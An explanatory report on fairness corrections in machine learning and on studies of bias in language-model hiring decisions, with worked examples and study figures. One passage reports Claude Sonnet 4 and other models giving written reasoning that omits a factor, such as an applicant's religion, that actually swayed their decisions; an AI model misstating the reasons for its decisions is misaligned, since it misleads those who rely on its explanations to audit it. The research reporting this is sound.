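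Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, using data on income and on credit. In both cases, the corrections narrowed the gap by improving results for the worse-served group and worsening them for the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues say the losses were not needed to produce the gain. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most methods reduced the gap in detection rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

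Reporting only the gap between two groups hides whether either became worse off. If their rates fell from 80% and 60% to 50% each, the gap would shrink from 20 points to zero. Reporting each group's rate would show that both had become worse off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum rate for every group. If the hospital required the model to detect at least 70% of cancers in each group, it would have no reason to lower the rate for white patients. A gap of 10 points would remain, but nobody would miss treatment merely to make two numbers equal. The hospital would still have to choose the minimum and decide how many false alarms to accept to reach it.

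The objection to levelling down is weaker when people compete for something scarce. An employer with ten jobs can give more of them to women only by giving fewer to men, so the men's loss is not levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues also accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an unfair advantage that an institution could not afford to extend to everyone, such as the unusually generous funding that some American colleges give to men's sports.

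### Correcting several characteristics together

Developers can avoid some of these spillovers by correcting for several characteristics at once. In the welfare example, the city could apply the reweighting formula to all four rows of the table instead of to the two nationalities. Suspicious Dutch parents would get a weight of 0.2 × 0.48 / 0.10 = 0.96, and other suspicious Dutch applicants would get 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.14 = 1.37. Every row would then be 48% suspicious in the weighted data, leaving no gap between nationalities, between parents and others, or between combinations of the two.

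Correcting one characteristic at a time can widen the gap on another. If the city reweighted the original data only by whether applicants had children, the gap between nationalities would grow from 20 points to 20.7. Chen and colleagues point out that a second correction can also undo an earlier one. The reweighting tool in AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, accepts one characteristic or several.

Chen and colleagues also tested correcting for more than one characteristic at once, and measured the largest gap between any two groups defined by a combination of characteristics. If four such groups had selection rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, for example, the gap would be 30 points. Joint reweighting reduced the gap in 90.0% of scenarios. FairMask, which replaces the protected characteristics in the model's input with predicted ones, reduced it in 93.3%, and MAAT, which combines models trained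 for accuracy with models trained for fairness, reduced it in 98.3%. On average, these three methods shrank the gap by between a fifth and just over a third, depending on the measure.

Across all 11 methods, correcting for characteristics jointly reduced accuracy by 2.4% on average, only slightly more than the 2.1% lost when the researchers corrected for one. The loss on another performance measure, which gives more weight to the rarer outcome, roughly doubled from 0.8% to 1.7%. Joint correction was not always effective. Reject option classification, for example, reduced the largest gap in only 6.7% of scenarios.

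Kearns and colleagues' method alternates between two programs. One finds the group with the worst gap in false positive rates, and the other adjusts the model to reduce the gaps found so far. They weighted each gap by the share of people it affected. On the violent crime data, the largest weighted gap fell from 0.026 to less than 0.005. For a group containing a tenth of the population, that would be equivalent to a gap shrinking from 26 percentage points to less than 5. The model's overall error rate rose from 12% to 16%.

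In a simpler test on the same data, the bias reversed before it shrank. The original model wrongly labelled mostly white communities as violent more often than mostly black ones. By the seventh round of correction, the model made this mistake more often for black communities, and by the thirteenth the bias had reversed again. The swings then became smaller, and after about 1,300 rounds the worst result was a tenth of its original size. Someone who stopped at the seventh round might have concluded that the correction had only reversed the bias. All these results come from the data Kearns and colleagues used to train the models, so the gaps could be larger for new cases.

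### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model's scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, including groups that overlap. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the groups and start with any set of scores.
2. Within each group, compare each score with the share of people with that score who have the property.
3. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, shift those people's scores to remove the difference.
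4. Check all the groups again, because one adjustment can disturb another, and stop when every difference is within the tolerance.

Suppose the labels in the welfare example are correct, and a model gives all 1,000 applicants a score of 48%. The procedure first changes the score to 40% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, to match the share of each group that is suspicious. Among Dutch applicants, 50% of parents and 35% of the others are suspicious, so the procedure then changes their scores to 50% and 35%. The scores for non-Dutch parents and other non-Dutch applicants are already correct, so the procedure ends.

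Correcting the scores for parents has not undone the correction for nationality, because the average Dutch score is still 40%. Each adjustment lowers the mean squared error, in this case from 0.250 to 0.240 and then to 0.237. The error cannot fall below zero, so the procedure must eventually end. So a correction can improve the scores for several characteristics and make them more accurate overall.

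*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) shows that multicalibration is possible for any collection of large groups. Size matters because each comparison requires enough people. Estimating a share to within 5 percentage points usually takes about 380 people, so if a model sorts people into ten equally common score bands, a group would need about 3,800 members in the data. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, this means 380,000 records. Amsterdam had about 3,400 records, which would include only about 34 members of such a group. Developers can accept a wider tolerance or combine small groups, but either choice weakens the protection.

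The method also requires data on the characteristics that define the groups, and it guarantees nothing for a group that nobody listed. If Amsterdam had listed only nationality and sex, parents could still have received misleading scores.

Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration does not equalize selection rates or error rates across groups. It also depends on accurate labels. If investigators in the example had labelled non-Dutch applicants too harshly, multicalibration would reproduce their bias, while reweighting would counteract it. If the labels were correct, reweighting would make the scores less accurate.

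## Did training language models against bias reverse its direction?

Post-training has made language models favour women and black candidates more when they compare résumés. The evidence that post-training reversed an earlier bias against those groups is weaker, because it depends largely on one 2023 model. Post-training also slightly lowered disabled candidates' chances.

In an early public case of overcorrection, in February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew black and Asian people when users asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people, and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong. Anyone could see that mistake in a single picture, but a preference in hiring is harder to notice because it appears only in averages over many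 decisions.

### Hiring decisions by models from 2023 to 2026

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models that eight developers released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States, with four pairs of candidates for each advert. The candidates in a pair differed only in name, one distinctively black and the other distinctively white. The researchers had each model act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

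This gave 24,024 pairs per model. A pair provides evidence of bias only if the two candidates got different answers. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, this happened in 1,396 pairs, of which 953 favoured the white name and 443 the black one. The difference of 510 gave white candidates a lead of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. In a field experiment at 108 large American companies, human employers favoured white applicants by 1.6 points.

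Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black candidates, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern by sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women and two showed no significant gap. The table gives results for half of the models.

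| Model | Release | Lead by race | Lead by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | White, 2.12 points | Men, 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | Not significant | Women, 5.80 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | Black, 0.61 points | Women, 1.85 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | Black, 3.01 points | Women, 0.84 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | Not significant | Women, 0.53 points |
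| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | Black, 1.60 points | Women, 0.67 points |

Most of these gaps are small, but the same gap matters more when a model rejects most candidates. Claude 3 Haiku answered "yes" for only 25% of candidates, so with its 5.8-point gap, women got interviews about a quarter more often than men.

Gao and colleagues suggest that models first reproduced bias from their pre-training text, then overcorrected because of post-training, and became more neutral as developers improved their methods. The three OpenAI models in the table fit this account, but other developers' models fit it less well. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest lead for black candidates. The models also differ in size and pre-training data, so post-training may not explain all the differences between them.

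The larger problem is that the "before" side is a single model, GPT-3.5, and other studies of its bias have conflicting results. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) had GPT-3.5 score résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average. Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men, but black women scored 0.38 points higher than white men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier test, JobFair, also found GPT-3.5 biased against men. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive bias by race and gender while the other found none.

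A reversal on gender is doubtful, because GPT-3.5 may already have favoured women in many tests. The evidence for a reversal on race is somewhat better, but it would be much stronger if several models from 2023 or earlier had favoured white candidates in the same test.

### The same models before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) provide more direct evidence about the cause in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. They tested 29 models, including ten pairs of a pre-trained model and its post-trained version.

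The researchers created fictional résumés for 177 American occupations. They made eight versions of each résumé, covering every combination of sex, race (black or white) and whether the candidate reported a disability. The models then chose between two candidates who also differed in qualifications. Each model made 70,800 choices, from which the researchers estimated how much weight it gave to each characteristic and qualification.

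The 20 post-trained models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men, which means a woman would be chosen over an equally qualified man about 53 times in 100. They selected black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

In the matched pairs, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large because the effects were very small before post-training. The next table shows the estimates as a candidate's chance of winning against an equally qualified rival.

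| Contest | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black candidate against white candidate | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled candidate against non-disabled candidate | 49.1% | 47.8% |

The researchers measured each weight in log odds, the natural logarithm of one candidate's chance of winning divided by the other's. The weight for women rose from 0.0255 to 0.1263. This increase of 0.1008 is almost four times the starting value, which gives the 396% figure.

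These results show that further training amplified the models' existing biases rather than reversing them. On average, the pre-trained models already leaned slightly towards women and black candidates and slightly against disabled ones.

Some of the amplification also has little to do with sex, race or disability. The pre-trained models chose almost at random and gave very little weight to qualifications. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, so the models became more sensitive to nearly everything on a résumé.

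Dividing the weight of a characteristic by the weight of a qualification removes this general change. Measured this way, the advantage for women still grew, but by far less than 396%. Being a woman counted as much as 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 years afterwards. The advantage grew by about half relative to technology skills, and by less relative to the other qualifications.

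For disability, the same calculation gives the opposite result. Reporting a disability was equivalent to having 1.6 fewer years of education before post-training and 0.9 fewer afterwards. A disabled candidate is now less likely to be chosen over an equally qualified rival, but an extra year of education makes up for more of the penalty. Both comparisons are valid, but the 152% increase in the penalty reflects only the first.

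The matched pairs measure the effect of post-training as a whole, which also teaches a model to follow instructions, so they can't isolate the effect of training against bias. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates, and suggested that efforts to correct bias during post-training were the cause. *Hire Me or Not?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raised a similar possibility after finding that GPT-4o-mini favoured women. A direct test would compare two copies of a model that differed only in whether their training included material against bias, and none of these studies did this.

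### Comparison with human employers

Wang and colleagues compared the models with a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to human employers.

| Group | Positive responses from human employers | Selections by post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black candidates, compared with white ones | 32% fewer | 9% more |
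| Disabled candidates, compared with others | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The models reverse the human gap on race, enlarge a gap that already favoured women, and greatly reduce the gap on disability. The model figures differ slightly from those above because the researchers combined the models differently.

The size of the reversal on race depends on which employers the models are compared with. The models' gap is about three quarters smaller than the average in the review, and in the opposite direction. But in the field experiment at large American companies, black applicants received only about 9% fewer positive responses, and the models' gap in their favor is almost as large.

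The comparison is also rough. The human employers received applications for real vacancies and could respond to as many as they liked, while the models had to pick one of two candidates. The résumés given to the models also stated race and disability outright, whereas in experiments on race with human employers, a name usually signals it.

### Why did disabled candidates fare worse?

Post-training made the models give all three disadvantaged groups more credit for the same general skills, but the overall gain was smallest for disabled candidates. The models also treated all three groups less favorably when a résumé listed no work experience: in the post-trained models, women's advantage fell from 15% to 10%, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew from 7% to 11%. Disabled people looking for a first job may therefore face a larger penalty than the average suggests.

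Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose developers had published all of it. They examined 110,295 examples from the safety part of its post-training data. About 4.6% mentioned disability, while 5.8% mentioned gender and 5.1% mentioned race. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

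The researchers also measured how far changing one label on a résumé, for example from non-disabled to disabled, moved the model towards choosing or rejecting the candidate at each stage of its internal calculations. In the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training shifted the final stage in favour of women and black candidates but slightly against disabled ones.

The internal measurements show where in the model the difference appears, but they do not explain it, because the final stage comes just before the model's answer and should largely match it. Training data from one model family provide a plausible explanation, which researchers could test by adding more examples about disability, repeating the post-training and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

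### Studies that agree on the direction

Other researchers have found the same preferences with different methods. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for details that change a model's decisions. A language model suggests details that might matter, and the program creates two versions of each application, with and without the detail. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, they used résumés from earlier work by Karvonen and Marks, who had found similar biases by hand.

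All 22 gender biases that the search detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. These totals overstate the independent evidence, because the search often tested the same bias in several ways. For example, four of the 22 gender biases came from Claude Sonnet 4 in hiring alone. The totals also include only biases that the models rarely mentioned in their written reasoning.

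Hoffstedde and colleagues found that language models tended to favour women in a test using Japanese résumés, although women hold about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. They gave five models 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale. Four of the models significantly favoured women, and Llama 3.3 showed no significant gap. Telling the models to ignore names and gender made little difference, but removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect.

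### When the direction changes with the task

The wording of a job advert can change which group a model favours, without further training. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. They wrote two adverts for each of 20 jobs. One used inclusive language, such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome", and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be a coded way of excluding people.

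| Candidate | Average score, inclusive advert | Average score, "cultural fit" advert |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the gap in the first column "prosocial overcorrection". The "cultural fit" wording lowered scores most for black candidates. On average, this mainly removed their advantage, since white candidates still had the lowest score. With the "cultural fit" adverts, however, Mistral 7B scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones, a gap that is not visible in the average across models.

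In another part of the study, the researchers varied whether the adverts used words that people associate with men or with women. Women scored 0.42 points higher than men for adverts with words such as "collaborative", but 0.13 points lower for adverts with words such as "competitive".

This test probably exaggerates the effects because it gave the models no information about the candidates except their race or gender. An advert that welcomes underrepresented groups can also lead a model to recommend the job to them, even if the model doesn't favour them in general.

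Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, found that most models favoured men. They gave six mid-sized models 332,044 job adverts from an Indian government website and asked which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. Women's share of the recommendations ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma.

The direction of a model's bias can depend on the question. Llama 3.1 8B recommended the woman 41% of the time in this test, but it favoured women when Gao and colleagues tested it on full profiles. A model may rely more on which sex it associates with the job when it has no information about the two people.

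Ministral and Mistral 7B both come from the French company Mistral AI. Gao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Arcuschin and colleagues tested none of its models, so their results may make language models look more uniform than they are.

Résumé-ranking models that don't work like chatbots can favour white people. The University of Washington (2024) reported that three such models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time across more than 550 résumés. These models compared numerical representations of résumés and job descriptions rather than answering a question. Applicants suing the hiring-software company Workday also allege discrimination against black people and women, so employers should not assume that every commercial tool has the reversed bias.

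Averages by race can hide a difference between men and women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large experiment in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged black men with identical qualifications. Wang and colleagues looked for a combined effect of race and gender and found no significant one.

The direction of bias can also depend on the decision being made. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 120 résumés. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men, but most of them recommended lower pay for women. Across all industries, the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar.

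A model can still be biased when it selects women and men at equal rates. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it recommended women for half of the jobs, but most models still recommended women for the lower-paid ones. The jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women paid about 9% less than those for which it chose men.

### Is it a bias to favour a disadvantaged group?

Gao and colleagues hold that bias in either direction is unfair, because a hiring system should treat applicants equally regardless of race or sex. On this view, a white man who is denied an interview because of his name has the same complaint as a black woman who is denied one because of hers. He may have neither taken part in past discrimination nor benefited from it.

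Others might see the preference as a corrective. Models often screen applicants before human managers do, so a preference at the first stage could offset discrimination at the second. Suppose a model passes 50% of white applicants and 54% of black applicants to a manager, who interviews 10% of the white applicants and 9% of the black applicants it passes. Overall, 5.0% of white applicants and 4.9% of black applicants get an interview. If the model had passed 50% of both groups, only 4.5% of black applicants would have. But if the manager is unbiased and interviews 10% of both groups, the model's preference means that 5.4% of black applicants get an interview, compared with 5.0% of white applicants.

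Another argument is that if members of a group face higher barriers, the same achievement may be evidence of greater ability. Rambachan and Roth's work on biased selection relies on a similar idea. The post-trained models gave disadvantaged groups more credit for the same skills. But Wang and colleagues say it remains open whether such inferences are accurate, and a model could make them about applicants who never faced those barriers.

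Kitahara and Yamaguchi use "overcorrection" only as a description, because researchers disagree about whether such a preference is a bias or a corrective. They still count it as a departure from judging people on merit and think an audit should report it.

The corrective view can justify some preferences, but it fits the pattern in these models poorly. Human employers responded slightly more often to women than to men, yet the models gave women the largest advantage. Human employers penalized disabled people the most, yet the models gave them no advantage. The models' preference for women was stronger in better-paid occupations, where a corrective might be useful, but it did not depend significantly on how many women worked in the occupation.

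Employers also did not choose the size of the preference, and most would not know it was there. A company that wanted to offset its managers' bias could measure it and correct for it by the same amount, but a general-purpose model applies its preference whether or not the managers are biased. Wang and colleagues add that human discrimination is concentrated in a minority of companies, which regulators can in principle pursue one by one. If most employers used models with the same preferences, an applicant who lost out at one company would tend to lose out at others too.

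### From open to hidden bias

Post-training can also teach a model to avoid openly biased statements without removing the associations behind them. In the best-known study of this, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked what the writers were like. They adapted the method from experiments in which people judge speakers from recordings in different dialects.

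According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models were relatively positive about African Americans when the prompt named their race, but negative when only the dialect suggested it. The difference was especially large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The models also recommended speakers of African American English for less prestigious jobs.

This does not prove that training turned open bias into hidden bias, which would require hidden bias to grow. If open bias falls and hidden bias stays the same, total bias has fallen, although a test of open bias will make the model look less biased than it is. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hofmann and colleagues found human feedback largely ineffective against dialect bias and sometimes counterproductive. The main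 finding is therefore that hidden bias persisted, with some signs that training made it worse.

One possible mechanism involves reward models, whose scores during post-training determine which kinds of answers a language model learns to give. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English. Training with such scores could discourage racist statements and still teach the model that the dialect is inferior.

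Dialect bias also appears in more recent models. Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, with one tweet in each pair written in African American English. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the African American English tweets more negatively, and the gap grew when the prompt showed both tweets side by side, as a prompt for ranking job applicants might.

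Naming the dialect in the prompt widened the gap further. This contradicts the idea that post-trained models are biased only when the prompt leaves the group unstated. But the prompt named the dialect, not the writer's race, and developers may have trained the models to be careful about race but not dialect. The models were also rating tweets, so the ratings don't show how they would treat a job application.

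Another method adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people connect a group with certain words. Bai and colleagues (2025) asked language models to match each word in a list, such as "office" or "wedding", with one of two names. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, the study found widespread stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. A model that matches "wedding" with a woman's name may still treat female job applicants fairly, so the word test is weaker evidence about decisions than a paired test of résumés.

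Bias can also be hidden when a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its decision. In one example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 considered two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other after reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation cited religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

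GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related detail as a factor in 6% of its answers, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok was mainly more open about the factor, but someone who read only the explanations might mistake this for greater bias.

Hidden biases differ in direction. The unmentioned preferences in hiring and lending favoured minorities, while the dialect tests found bias against African American English. A black applicant could therefore benefit from a name but be disadvantaged by the wording of a cover letter. Varying both in the same application would show which effect is larger. The *ImplicitBBQ* results also showed that hidden bias does not appear in every model.

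## Which corrections have reduced bias without moving it?

Several corrections have shrunk a gap between groups without opening a comparable one anywhere researchers looked. The easiest bias to fix is unequal accuracy. Suppose speech recognition software mishears 5% of one group's words and 20% of another's. Its developers can collect more recordings of the second group and bring its error rate down to 5% without making the software worse for anyone.

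When the number of jobs or loans is fixed, one group can gain only if another loses, but that loss doesn't have to create a new bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply for 20 jobs, and the employer hires 14 men and 6 women. Moving four jobs to women gives each group ten. The men lose their advantage, but they would be at a disadvantage only if the employer moved more than four jobs. A language model can come close to equal treatment. In Gao and colleagues' hiring test, GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or sex.

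### More accurate face analysis

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. According to IEEE Spectrum, the programs were right almost every time for white men but only two thirds of the time for black women.

*Actionable Auditing* reports an August 2018 retest on the same photographs of members of parliament. All three companies named in the first study (IBM, Microsoft and Megvii) had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall, so worse performance for other groups cannot explain the smaller gaps.

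The second test also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's program still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. This suggests the gap had lasted because companies had little reason to fix it, rather than because it was technically hard.

The companies may have tuned their programs to the kind of photographs in the first test, so the improvement may be smaller for other pictures. Greater accuracy also does not always benefit the people being analyzed. If police use face analysis to track a community that objects to it, making the software more accurate for that community does not obviously help its members.

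### Predicting illness instead of cost

Changing what an American health-care model was trained to predict greatly reduced its racial bias. Hospitals used the model to choose patients with complex needs for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the model's scores with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

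The model did not use race as an input. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year, which its makers treated as a measure of need. But care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because black patients faced more barriers to getting care. The model therefore scored them as healthier than they were. At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

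The model's scores predicted cost about equally well for both races, so by one standard it was fair. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because cost understated how ill black patients were. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study the related problem of how to choose a model's inputs when its label is biased.

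Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

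The top 3% has a fixed size, so a larger share for black patients means a smaller one for white patients. But the places went to sicker people, as the last column shows, so a healthier patient who lost a place has little reason to call the change unfair. One could still argue that the bias moved to another measure, because a model that predicts illness will give the same score to equally sick black and white patients even when their costs differ, and an insurer trying to save money might object to that.

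The model's manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Obermeyer's team and the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The remaining gap was against black patients, so the bias had shrunk without reversing.

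According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were also meant to rely on other information, especially the doctor's expertise. Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health among them had been chosen.

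The 84% figure comes from a test on past records, and the researchers had not yet measured what happened when hospitals used a corrected model. They also compared only black and white patients, so the new label's effect on other groups is unknown.

Other developers could use the same approach if they can tell which label is least biased. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool meant to identify that label from a small sample. In a test on the cost and illness labels, it needed 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

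### Predictions for bail

Better predictions in bail decisions could help every group at once, because a court does not have to jail a fixed number of people. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the decisions of New York City judges with a model's predictions. They estimated that following the model could reduce both the number of people in jail and racial disparities without increasing crime.

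This was a simulation. As with a bank's rejected applicants, nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it from similar defendants whom judges did release. If judges jailed people for good reasons that the records omit, the estimate will be too optimistic. Arrest records can also reflect unequal policing, and judges might not follow the model's advice. The study is weaker evidence than the health-care case, where the researchers could check the scores against laboratory results and diagnoses.

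### Sharing out a fixed number of places

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tested corrections in four programmes that could help only a limited number of people. A Kansas county could offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in San Salvador most likely to drop out. The other two cases were housing inspections in San Jose, California, and a hypothetical scheme to help teachers whose fundraising requests might fail.

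The researchers looked at the true positive rate, which here is the share of people in need whom the programme would reach. Before correction, it was 50% higher for white people than for others in the Kansas data, and one group's rate was as much as 250% higher in the student data. Their correction had three steps:

1. Rank the members of each group by the model's score.
2. Choose a separate threshold for each group, so that the true positive rates are equal and the total number of places stays the same.
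3. Apply the thresholds to people from a later period.

In all four cases, the gaps shrank substantially in the later data. The share of selected people who needed help (the positive predictive value) changed by no more than 1 percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In a separate analysis of the Kansas data over several years, the original models reached white people at a rate 40% to 100% higher than black people, but after correction the rates were nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people varied more, probably because they were only about 11% of the population.

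An example with invented numbers shows why closing the gap can lose so few correct selections. Suppose the last white person to get one of the 500 places has a 52% chance of returning to jail, and the first non-white person to miss out has a 50% chance. Giving the place to the non-white person instead loses 0.02 correct selections on average. If 50 such swaps close the gap, the programme loses one correct selection in 500, or 0.2 percentage points.

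Amsterdam's correction appeared to work in tests but failed on later applicants. Rodolfa and colleagues found that the improvement from their correction lasted in later cohorts, although they used historical records and did not run a live trial.

The researchers expect larger trade-offs where places are less scarce or where a model predicts much better for one group than another. They also measured only one kind of gap on one characteristic at a time.

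### Choosing among equally accurate models

Separate thresholds require an organisation to use each person's group when it makes a decision. An organisation can instead train many models that don't use group membership, then choose one with a small gap between groups. This can work because equally accurate models may make mistakes about different people. Random differences in training, such as which records a model learns from and in what order, can change its predictions for people whose cases are uncertain.

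In the invented example below, two models assess 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from each group.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 250 | 200 | 250 | 200 |
| Would repay, but rejected | 10 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 30 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Approved in total | 270 (54%) | 160 (32%) | 230 (46%) | 210 (42%) |

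Each model makes 100 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. But the gap in approval rates is 22 percentage points with the first model and 4 with the second. The gap in true positive rates also falls, from 21 points to 4, though it now slightly favours group B. The gap in how often approved applicants repay, however, grows from 5 points to 8 and changes direction.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas worked out when accuracy and equal approval rates must conflict. In their example, a perfect model would approve 250 people in group A and 200 in group B. Changing the decision for 50 people would equalise the rates and leave the model 95% accurate. So for any model less than 95% accurate, there is a set of decisions that is at least as accurate and has no gap in approval rates.

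Their general result uses a measure of usefulness, the true positive rate minus *λ* times the false positive rate, where *λ* is the relative cost of a false positive. A conflict arises only if a model's usefulness is above:

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (difference in base rates)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups with the higher and lower base rates, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay. With *λ* equal to 1, the limit in the example is 0.91. Both models score about 0.80, so the claim that equal rates must reduce a model's usefulness could not justify the gap in either one.

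The proof assumes that the bank already knows who will repay. Laufer and colleagues point out that a fairer set of decisions can exist even if nobody can train a model to make them. They also proved that finding the model with the smallest possible gap can take too much computation to be practical, although a firm with full information can efficiently get very close.

Researchers tested a simple search on real data. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, drew up to 100 at random, and chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on a separate set of records. They then tested that version on new records. On the income dataset, the search reduced the gap for decision trees by 4.5 percentage points compared with the average version, with no significant loss of usefulness. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap fell by up to 1 point and usefulness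 rose slightly. For logistic regression, a simpler method, the gap fell by 1.7 points, but usefulness also fell.

On a smaller German credit dataset, the search did not significantly reduce the gap, partly because the gap was already small. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that less discriminatory alternatives exist "in nearly all cases", at least if a firm has to find them by retraining the same kind of model.

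The gains from retraining also become small fairly soon. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for deciding when to stop. A firm sets the cost of training another model and the value it places on a smaller gap. After each model, the rule calculates the most improvement the firm can expect from the next one, and the firm stops when even that would not be worth the cost. On credit and housing data, each new model after about 60 brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten.

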